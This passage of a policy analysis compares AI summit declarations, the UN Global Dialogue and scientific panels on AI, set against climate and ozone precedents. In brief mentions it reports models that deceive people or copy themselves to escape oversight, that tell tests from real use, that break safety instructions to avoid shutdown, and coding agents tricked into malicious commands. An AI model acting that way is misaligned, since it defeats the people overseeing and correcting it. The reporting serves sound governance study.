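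The UN co-chairs' summary is hard to compare with these texts because governments did not have to agree on it. It is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Its closest equivalent to an agreed text is a list of four areas where the chairs saw views converging. That list contains "risks" once and "safety" not at all, but at roughly 170 words it is too short to give a meaningful word frequency.

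### What the counts miss

Some of the words in the table have little to do with AI hazards. In the Seoul ministers' statement, one "safety" is from the phrase "social safety nets", and another is about protection from disasters and accidents. In the Paris text, two of the four are from a sentence praising the earlier summits.

Governments can also discuss hazards using other words. The New Delhi declaration has a section on secure and trusted AI, about 100 of its 890 words, in which governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Engineers could use a benchmark to find a dangerous flaw, so a count of zero overstates the decline. However, the section does not specify which flaws the benchmarks should detect or which kinds of system most need them.

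The Seoul ministers' statement is the most precise of the five texts, although it uses "risk" less often than the Bletchley text and never uses "harm". Governments at Bletchley had named worrying fields, such as biotechnology, whereas the ministers in Seoul described worrying capabilities. One was a model's ability to give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. Another was a tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also listed what an assessor should look at, including a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the larger system around it. Precision rose from the first summit, at Bletchley, to the second, in Seoul, and then fell sharply at the third.

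At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration that names no particular hazard. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including those ten, agreed on the detailed statement. Leaders usually leave details to ministers, and the leaders' annex does contain technical plans, such as exchanging data sets for testing models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that larger groups write better texts, but stronger evidence that a group of 27 can write a precise one.

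The Seoul text's precision may still be why China didn't sign it. The bargaining models predict that kind of loss, and China did sign the Paris and New Delhi texts, which committed signatories to less. But a single refusal could have many other causes.

Word counts don't measure depth either. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration, once in the Paris text and never in the other three. None of the five is legally binding, so the repetition mainly suggests that the drafters were anxious to reassure governments that they were making no commitments.

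### Promises from Seoul

The ministers in Seoul planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which the risk from a frontier model would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. This was their one promise that is easy to check. It was also potentially the most useful item in any of the texts, because Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that groups cooperate much better when they know where the danger begins.

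The Paris statement sets no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Still, 21 of the 27 countries that had made the promise signed the statement. The clearest failure to follow through in the summit series therefore came from governments that were already taking part before the membership grew.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each agreed to produce a framework by the Paris summit explaining how it assessed severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level, while no government accepted a comparable limit on itself.

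In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All were signatories, so 12 of the 20 signatories had done what they promised. Frameworks published since then are harder to credit to the summit, because California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. A published framework also shows only that a company has written down a procedure, which is easier than following it when a valuable model crosses one of the company's own thresholds.

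In New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two further commitments by a group of Indian and foreign developers. They would share anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and improve testing in different languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment includes a threshold or a promise to withhold a system, so they go into much less depth than Seoul's.

They still have some bearing on safety. Better tests in neglected languages could reveal models that refuse dangerous requests only in English. The ministers in Seoul had already recognised that testing methods must account for linguistic diversity, so the larger summit took up technical work from the smaller one. Statistics on use could also help if companies report misuse as well as the popularity of their products.

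### Why the wording changed

The changes from one summit to the next show how closely the possible causes overlap. The last column combines both words and uses the ministers' statement for Seoul.

| Step | States endorsing | Main host | US administration | "Risk" and "safety" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 28 to 27 | Changed, but the UK stayed as co-host | Same | 26 to 24 |
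| Seoul to Paris | 27 to 57 | Changed | Changed | 24 to 6 |
| Paris to New Delhi | 57 to 87 | Changed, from one co-chair of Paris to the other | Same | 6 to 0 |

The language on hazards remained while the membership stayed about the same size, and weakened both times the membership grew. Critics of a larger membership would expect this pattern, but the host also changed both times, which could also explain it.

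The dates suggest that the hosts widened the agenda. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. France had therefore dropped "safety" from the title eight months before Donald Trump returned to office and nine months before people from over 100 countries arrived in Paris. The United Kingdom, which had chosen the narrow subject at Bletchley, also helped to widen it. Before the Seoul summit, its prime minister and the South Korean president jointly promoted innovation, safety and inclusivity as the themes, according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

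The preparations for Paris also involved a fairly small group. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a working group of 29 states (one more than at Bletchley), six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, which met for seven months. The group still covered a broad range of subjects, from technical standards and safety frameworks to ethics guidelines. Its two chairs came from the French and Indian governments, whose priorities evidently mattered more than the number of states involved.

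Governments could add subjects without pushing hazards out, as ministers did in Seoul by writing a longer text. The safety section of their statement has about 690 words, twice as many as the innovation section and more than half as many as the whole Bletchley declaration. In Paris and New Delhi, governments covered even more subjects in about half the space.

### The United States in Paris and New Delhi

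The United States is harder to rule out as a cause. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to delegations dated 7 February, contains the near-final text of the Paris statement. That text already used "risk" only once and "safety" four times, but Trump had by then been in office for 18 days. If *The Times* correctly reported that his government insisted on leaving out existential risk, American pressure may have removed stronger wording at a late stage.

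The United States did not sign the statement, whatever concessions the drafters made. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government also refused to sign, but for a nearly opposite reason, saying that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

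A year later, the United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which says less about hazards than the Paris text they had refused. The US endorsement is consistent with Vance's speech. Britain's is harder to explain, because its objection to the Paris text should have applied even more strongly to the New Delhi one.

The New Delhi declaration was also largely complete before the summit. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already lacked both words and differs from the final version only in minor language corrections. It was a revised version, according to the accompanying note, so governments had seen at least one earlier text. Before that date, someone may have had a request for stronger wording rejected or a request for weaker wording accepted.

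India, the host, chose the seven themes that organise the declaration. Each theme has roughly its own section, and only one, trustworthiness, is mainly about hazards. Safety was therefore likely to get a small share of the text whether 30 countries endorsed it or 90.

The number of countries may still have influenced the text if the host wanted them all to sign. The endorsing countries include China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which agree on very little, so a host seeking all their signatures has good reason to leave out any word that one of them might reject. Broad membership would then have diluted the text even if no newcomer had asked for weaker wording. However, nearly every UN member can accept general language on safety. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus, which the leaders in Seoul welcomed. Wide membership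 probably makes it harder to agree on specific hazards and thresholds, but it did not require India to omit safety.

Small groups can also choose to focus on growth. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring rapid growth in AI. That group was only slightly larger than the one at Bletchley, but its convenor had different aims. The choices of hosts and founding members explain the record better than the number of members does, although size may also have contributed in New Delhi.

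### What the newcomers wanted

The countries at Bletchley resolved to strengthen their cooperation on frontier risks and to "broaden it with further countries". They intended more states to join the work on misuse and loss of control, but as more states joined, the work changed.

Those who favour a wider agenda argue that the original one suited a few rich countries. In their view, a poor country that cannot afford computing power or trained staff has little reason to send diplomats to discuss models it may never be able to build. The United Nations says its dialogue is meant to make AI governance reflect the priorities of all countries, not just the most technologically advanced. The Indian hosts built their declaration around the principle of welfare for all.

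Poorer countries did not necessarily object to the technical work. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, as did Chile, India, Indonesia and the Philippines. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which governments acknowledged in the Paris statement, includes minimising risks among its five areas of focus, alongside benefits, skills, investment and cooperation. African governments appear to want both protection and development, so their position gives no obvious reason to drop either from the agenda.

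Some newcomers asked for stricter limits than the founders had. After the UN session, civil society groups proposed a set of red lines for the co-chairs to include in their summary. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, these included bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The last ban falls within the Bletchley agenda, although critics might have expected these groups to shift discussion away from it.

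The gap between "capacity-building" and "safety" may also be smaller than it looks. eTrade for all reports that Urvashi Aneja, who directs the research group Digital Futures Lab in India, said in Geneva that "one of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity". Developing countries need help to evaluate systems, set standards for the ones they buy and report incidents. Governments ranked capacity-building first before the Geneva session, but those that wanted such help could still have been asking for safety work.

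None of this settles the matter for those who fear dilution, because time on a programme is limited even when everyone means well. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul needed months of work by specialists. A summit that also launches platforms on jobs, energy, science and skills has fewer officials available for that work, even if every delegation supports it. The dilution argument is strongest on follow-through. The plan for thresholds could disappear in Paris without any participant opposing it, because the host had other priorities and no member was willing to insist on it.

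It is sensible to judge the wider agenda by whether it produces technical work of its own. The New Delhi commitment on testing in more languages would meet that standard if companies carried it out and published the results, but a charter on access to AI resources would not, even though it might be useful for development.

### The first UN dialogue

The Geneva session in July 2026 drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Safety had a larger formal share of the programme than in New Delhi. One of the four thematic discussions covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the UN's recording of it, *Thematic discussion 3*, lasts almost three hours. The others were on the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries, and human rights.

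That share shrank in the chairs' summary, where three of the four areas of convergence correspond to the discussions on opportunities, the AI divide and human rights. The fourth concerns international cooperation and the UN's role. None corresponds to the discussion on safety. Either governments agreed on too little on safety, or the chairs thought other subjects more promising. The largest forum gave safety a reasonable amount of attention, but less of that attention led to anything its members might build on.

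Child protection was the closest the UN Global Dialogue came to a specific hazard. Joris de Mooij, writing for the Center on International Cooperation, singles it out among the themes the chairs emphasised. It falls outside a narrow definition of the technical agenda, but under a wider one it is a good candidate for early progress, because governments can specify the victims and measure many of the harms, and few states would want to oppose it.

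De Mooij sees a familiar tension in universal forums, which have legitimacy but struggle to agree on more than the minimum all members will accept. Several of the experts Tanner and colleagues heard from in July thought the session had given governments in the global South their first real chance to influence AI governance, and that the UN's new scientific panel had moved the discussion beyond capacity-building. Others found the session abstract.

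The EU and the United States, the two powers with the most influence over AI regulation and development outside China, took different approaches. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It took part without trying to shape an outcome on safety, and the session produced no joint text for it to refuse.

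The speed of AI progress is a further worry. The UN panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow to about three to six times its current level in the ten months before the dialogue meets again. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the safety theme, argued after the session that governments already have a roadmap for dealing with the risks (*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay, 2026). If so, the lack of a body responsible for carrying out these ideas is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of them.

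Invited speakers made more specific proposals in September at a high-level meeting on AI of the UN Security Council, which has only 15 members, five of them with a veto. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. These requests show what experts and companies wanted, not what governments would accept.

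Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested at the same meeting that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The summits kept adding both countries and subjects, whereas Amodei's proposal would combine the widest possible membership with a single hazard. States that have renounced biological weapons would give up little by agreeing, so wide support is plausible. For the same reason, the ban would require little new of them unless it came with duties to test models and share the findings.

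The dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October, the United Nations announced that the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea would be the new co-chairs. They have to find common understandings, a harder task than the first co-chairs had. The General Assembly has so far authorised no session after the second, so states that want the dialogue to continue will need to show results. That could encourage either a small, concrete agreement or a long list of subjects on which nobody disagrees.

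### The Geneva summit in June 2027

Seven weeks later, on 21 and 22 June, Switzerland will host the fifth summit in the original series, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and using it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. Safety thus returns to the host's stated aims and nominally makes up half the agenda, compared with one theme in seven in New Delhi.

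The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to help shape the summit's direction. She led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025, so she has experience with demanding technical work that many states pay for together. Preparatory events will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The government expects to spend about six million francs and says sponsors must have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

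Switzerland does not plan to return to a small guest list. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister for communications, Albert Rösti, said participation by everyone, including developing countries, would be one of the main questions in 2027. He also wants closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. If a wide summit under this host produced a text as precise as the one from Seoul, it would be the best evidence yet that the host matters more than the number of participants. A vague text would be less informative, since it could result either from the summit's size or from giving the first half of the motto priority over the second.

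The Swiss organisers have deliberately left the framework open to new developments, so they could still take up the thresholds that ministers promised in 2024. They would have to make enough progress for others to continue the work, because the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028 and can choose its own themes under the present arrangements.

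## How scientific panels keep their findings technical

Governments that cannot agree on a technical text can still ask a scientific panel, whose experts do not negotiate policy, to assess the evidence. AI has two such panels. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at Bletchley, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Panels on climate change and the ozone layer have existed for more than 35 years, alongside treaties that nearly every country has joined.

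| | Climate panel (IPCC) | Ozone panels | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau that governments elect, from nominations | Governments appoint the chairs, who recruit most other members | The UK chose the chair, who leads an independent team | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The experts | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
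| Question | Causes, effects and control of climate change | Whether limits on certain chemicals are adequate and feasible | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years | Every four years, with yearly technical reports | Yearly, with interim updates | Yearly, with briefs on single subjects |
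| Must governments respond? | No | They must review their limits at least every four years | No | No |

### How governments edit the climate panel's summaries

The IPCC, which wrote the report on 1.5°C of warming, has 195 member governments. Outside experts and governments comment on its authors' drafts. Governments then accept the full report without going through its wording.

They treat the short summary for policymakers differently. In a session of about a week, the chair puts the authors' draft on a screen one sentence at a time, and any delegation can object or propose changes. The authors in the room check each proposal against the full report and can reject any that contradict it. If delegations still disagree about a sentence, the chair sends it to a smaller group of delegates and authors, who look for wording everyone can accept. If they find none, the sentence is usually deleted.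 The authors can therefore block false additions but have much less power to prevent governments from removing accurate statements.

An objection is likely in a group this large. The April 2014 session in Berlin drew 107 governments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). If each had a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, as in the bargaining example, at least one government would object to about two thirds of the sentences.

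At that session, governments also made well-documented political edits to the summary of a report on how to limit emissions. A leaked draft sorted countries into four income groups and included figures showing that recent growth in emissions came largely from expanding economies in the developing world. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, compared the draft with the approved summary and found that governments had deleted the figures and text on income groups. Both remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

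Developing countries feared that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, The Third Pole reported. India, China, Brazil, Botswana and others also objected to the method, arguing that keeping a country in one group regardless of its emissions per person could distort the results, according to Third World Resurgence. Saudi Arabia called the groupings "unacceptable", and the IPCC's minutes record its reservations. Saudi Arabia had a particular interest because the World Bank classes it as a high-income country, while the climate treaty treats it as a developing one.

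Rich countries also had text removed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had deleted almost three quarters of the summary's section on that subject. According to Stavins, the only way to get approval was to remove whatever made any one government uncomfortable.

These cuts removed information about responsibility and how countries might cooperate. The approved summary still included the scale of the technical task, stating that global emissions would have to fall by 40% to 70% between 2010 and the middle of the century. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that in 2023 Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out.

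Defenders of line-by-line approval say it makes the summaries more useful. Chris Field, who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, called the process "a little jewel" because scientists learn whether governments understand them (quoted in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*). Field, who was judging a process he had helped to run, and three colleagues found that summaries were often slightly longer but clearer after approval. In the summary they followed closely, authors made most revisions before the final session, in response to written comments. This suggests that written comments could provide much of the benefit without giving governments a veto.

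Approval should also make it harder for governments to dismiss the findings later, since they have accepted every sentence. But in Katowice, four governments refused to "welcome" the report on 1.5°C of warming, although they belonged to the panel that had approved its summary by consensus two months earlier. Their approval had not committed them to welcoming the report or to cutting emissions. It may have helped later, when the Glasgow conference used the report's main numbers.

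Governments can also influence when a panel's reports come out, so accurate findings can still arrive too late to be used. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* describes a meeting that approved the outlines of the next assessment but did not settle its timetable. The group warned that the reports might come too late for the next global stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

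### How the ozone panels fed stricter rules

In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. By 2009, every UN member had ratified it. Its rules became much stricter over the same period, contrary to the expectation that broader membership leads to weaker commitments.

The treaty restricts chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. Their first replacements, HCFCs, damage ozone less. Later replacements, HFCs, don't damage it but do warm the climate.

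| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Developed countries agree to halve CFCs by 1998 |
| 1990 | They agree to end CFCs by 2000 |
| 1992 | They bring that date forward to 1996 and agree to phase out HCFCs |
| 2007 | Developing countries' deadline for HCFCs moves from 2040 to 2030 |
| 2016 | Governments agree to cut HFCs by 80% or more over about 30 years |

The treaty requires governments to assess their controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts beforehand. One panel studies the ozone layer, another the effects of ultraviolet light, and a third the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. The third has technical committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire extinguishers. Their members include engineers from the industries concerned, who can judge whether and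 by when a factory could stop using a chemical.

The panels first reported in 1989. The scientists found that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country complied with the 1987 cuts. The technology panel concluded that countries could reduce CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Governments therefore knew that their target was too weak and that industry could meet a much stronger one. The next year, they agreed to end CFCs altogether.

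Governments do not edit these reports, but they can decline to follow them. When they agree to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, this "adjustment" binds every party after about six months, without new ratifications. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. In practice the parties have reached consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

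Engineers from industry may overstate how hard it is to replace a product their employers sell. Governments also bargained over exemptions. Farmers in the United States kept using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, for years after the treaty's 2005 deadline because the parties granted "critical use" exemptions for crops such as strawberries. A technical committee reviewed these requests, but governments made the decision, and the amounts for the United States caused some of the sharpest arguments in the treaty's history.

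Poorer countries got about ten years longer than the founders to meet most of the early targets, and in 1990 governments created a fund to pay their extra costs, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for this help. If they had stayed out, their growing production could have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere.

The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. It also pays for government offices that collect data and enforce the rules in more than 140 developing countries. The technology panel estimates how much money the fund will need, so governments negotiate over a costed plan. As in the statistical study of environmental treaties, assistance let the treaty combine demanding targets with a large membership. Capacity-building was part of the technical work here, because each grant was meant to remove a known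 quantity of a particular chemical.

The panels do not deserve all the credit for the CFC treaty's success. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. A panel on fossil fuels or AI would have a harder job even with the same rules, because replacing a coal industry costs far more than replacing CFCs, and nobody has a drop-in substitute for a dangerous AI capability.

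### The AI Safety Report and its advisers

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the United Kingdom asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

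The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including a writing team of over 30. Advisers nominated by governments gave "technical feedback only", and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed the text. The writers had full discretion over the content, so no government or company could remove a sentence. The British government is still involved, because its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a Canadian research institute.

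Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers to the second edition. The countries were all those that attended Bletchley except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand, and they included China and Saudi Arabia. The United States had backed the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to endorse it. On a panel that requires line-by-line approval, the United States could have demanded changes to the summary or blocked it, but this report was published without its endorsement.

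After consultations, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright from the second edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The table of contents divides the main text as follows.

| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background, capabilities and forecasts | 28 | 22% |
| Malicious use | 26 | 20% |
| Reliability | 5 | 4% |
| Loss of control | 8 | 6% |
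| Jobs and human autonomy | 12 | 9% |
| Risk management, including testing and safeguards | 50 | 38% |

About 65% of the text concerns misuse, loss of control, or ways of measuring and reducing risks. Much of it is also precise. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous capability before release.

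The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, covers what researchers should study next rather than what they already know. It came out of a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They sorted research into assessing risks, building systems that behave reliably, and controlling systems after deployment. They also looked for work that rivals could safely share, such as methods for verifying safety claims, reasoning that an accident would hurt everyone.

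The meeting shows that Chinese and American specialists can agree on a detailed technical list when their governments do not have to sign it or pay for any of it. But the participants had chosen to attend a safety conference, so they were unlikely to dispute that safety research matters.

### Forty scientists and a universal mandate

The UN panel answers to a much larger group of governments. The General Assembly set its size at 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The assembly also asked for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes.

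More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, and the secretary-general recommended 40 people from 37 countries. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

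According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions, including a bank. Neither objection stopped the appointments because the assembly can decide by majority. Under a consensus rule, the panel might not exist. Other governments tried to influence the panel's work in advance. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue", and Britain asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

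The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. It had held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents eight main findings, which can be sorted by subject:

| Subject | Findings |
|---|---|
| Evaluation, control and misuse | 2 |
| Concentration of AI development, access, capacity and conditions for useful adoption | 4 |
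| Information and human rights | 2 |

The two findings in the first row take up roughly three of the chapter's 13 pages. The sorting is debatable, because the AI Safety Report treats influence campaigns as malicious use. Counting the finding on information that way would raise the share from a quarter to three eighths, still well below 65%. Later chapters add some material on security, including two pages on models that find software flaws. But "loss of control" appears only about five times in the document, and biological misuse is barely mentioned beyond an entry in a list of evidence gaps.

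The panel is often specific about the hazards it does describe. Its members warn that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that governments mostly receive the results developers choose to share. They cite research in which attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. They also report laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

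The panel's breadth added technical content as well as material on development, including hazards that a narrower group could easily have overlooked. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data, and the panel warns that safeguards designed elsewhere may also miss local misuse, such as scams that use East African mobile payments.

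Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the panel for placing the global South at the centre of AI governance. The four findings on access and capacity include some material that bears directly on safety, such as the lack of capacity to test models, but they also cover productivity, talent and investment, which are separate from whether a system is dangerous.

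Even without a government veto, the members had to agree among themselves. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, described the report at its launch as "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which pulls a report towards the centre. The published disclaimer describes a looser standard of broad consensus, in which members need not endorse every point. Under either standard, 40 experts may understate a danger that a few of them understand best, much as groups in the information-sharing experiments neglected what only one member knew.

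### What protects a panel's focus

Independence alone evidently does not keep a panel focused on hazards. Bengio leads the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. Governments cannot edit either text. The two differ mainly in their assignments. Governments at Bletchley wanted to know about the safety of advanced AI, while the General Assembly asked for "opportunities, risks and impacts". A UN panel that spent half its pages on loss of control would have neglected much of that request.

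Fewer governments also back the AI Safety Report, so the two AI panels differ in both mandate and membership. The older panels help separate these causes. The climate panel and the ozone treaty each have nearly 200 members, but the ozone committees answer much narrower questions and can say by what year a particular use of a chemical will be replaceable. The scope of a panel's question therefore predicts the precision of its findings better than the number of member governments does.

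A panel with a broad scope may even help another panel keep a narrow one. Bengio and colleagues wrote that their reduced scope would complement the UN panel, which covers broader concerns. Between 2024 and 2026, the AI summit declarations lost nearly all their language on risk, while the report that began at the first summit focused on risk more closely. This is good evidence that a panel can keep its focus after the forum it came from turns to other subjects.

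People who thought the original agenda too narrow could object to this division of labour, because bias and privacy have moved from a long report with a large writing team to a much shorter one that the UN panel wrote in about three months. The panel can correct this imbalance. It plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. But the briefs will need time and money, and the panel's donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and one private foundation.

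The wider mandate also makes it harder to separate evidence from policy. At the launch, Bengio said that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep the two apart. Yet in its report the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. It may be, but whether the UN should host such talks is a political question, and staff from several UN agencies served as the panel's rapporteurs. A committee with a narrower task, such as judging whether a given test detects a given capability, would have less occasion to recommend the UN as a host.

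Frequent reports matter more for AI than for climate. If the length of software tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling at the pace the UN panel reported, it would double at least eight times during the shortest of the climate panel's usual cycles. Yearly reports are much better, but they can still be out of date within months, so both AI panels have arranged to publish shorter updates.

### From a sound report to a decision

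UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). An AFP reporter at the same event pointed out that describing the science had not been enough for climate change, which governments have known about for decades. Bengio answered that the UN had given the search for common policy to the Global Dialogue.

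The link between the panel and the dialogue is weak. The panel presents its report at the dialogue each year and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but governments have no duty to accept, reject or answer its findings. In Geneva, the panel warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, but safety was not among the chairs' four areas of convergence. The AI Safety Report had been no more influential at the earlier summit in New Delhi. India's technology minister endorsed thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the report's foreword, but the declaration that India drafted for the summit the same month contains none.

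The absence of American government support matters more for regulating AI companies than for writing the scientific reports. Two Americans sit on the UN panel and many others worked on the AI Safety Report, so both projects had access to American expertise, and scientists can describe the risks without the government's approval. But rules for the companies that run the largest AI clusters depend heavily on that approval, because three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known clusters is in the United States, according to the UN panel.

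AI forums could adopt the ozone treaty's requirement to review its rules, but not its power to tighten them by vote. Governments might agree to answer each of a panel's main findings within six months, saying whether they accept it and what they will do. They would not have to agree with one another, so a single objector could not block the process, and the scientists would keep control of their text. A government could still reply with platitudes, but others could see which findings it had avoided.

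Panels also need evidence that the companies under study do not control. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and scientists used other measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and China tightened enforcement. The scientists could sample the air without any factory's permission. Nobody can examine an unreleased AI model that way, so a panel that wants to check a developer's claims will need governments to secure access for independent testers.

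## What small groups beside large forums have achieved

After a scientific panel describes a hazard, governments still have to decide what to do about it, and nearly 200 delegations cannot draft a text together. In *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992), the political scientist Miles Kahler argued that large negotiations can still succeed because they hand much of the drafting and bargaining to small groups. If he is right, a forum's total membership is a poor guide to how many people work on any technical question.

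### Groups inside a forum and groups outside it

About 160 states took part in the UN conference on the law of the sea between 1973 and 1982. An informal group of legal experts from a few dozen of these states, led by the Norwegian jurist Jens Evensen, worked out much of the text on coastal states' rights to fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Committee chairs combined results like these into a single draft, and the full conference negotiated over it before adopting the treaty by 130 votes to 4. The small groups had not settled every dispute. The United States voted against the treaty, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining.

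Evensen's group worked inside the forum, and its text had no force until the other delegations accepted it. A minilateral group, by contrast, is a small set of states, chosen for how much they matter to a problem, that negotiates outside or beside a body open to all states. Its members can act without waiting for other states, but their agreement does not bind outsiders.

Small groups inside a forum can lose the support of the members they leave out. At the World Trade Organization's 1999 conference in Seattle, many African, Caribbean and Latin American ministers were not in the rooms where a few delegations bargained. They announced that they would not join a consensus on the result, and the conference collapsed, although disagreements among the largest traders had already made a deal unlikely. Ten years later, Bolivia and Venezuela helped block the Copenhagen climate accord, which the leaders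 of roughly 30 other countries had drafted.

### What climate clubs delivered

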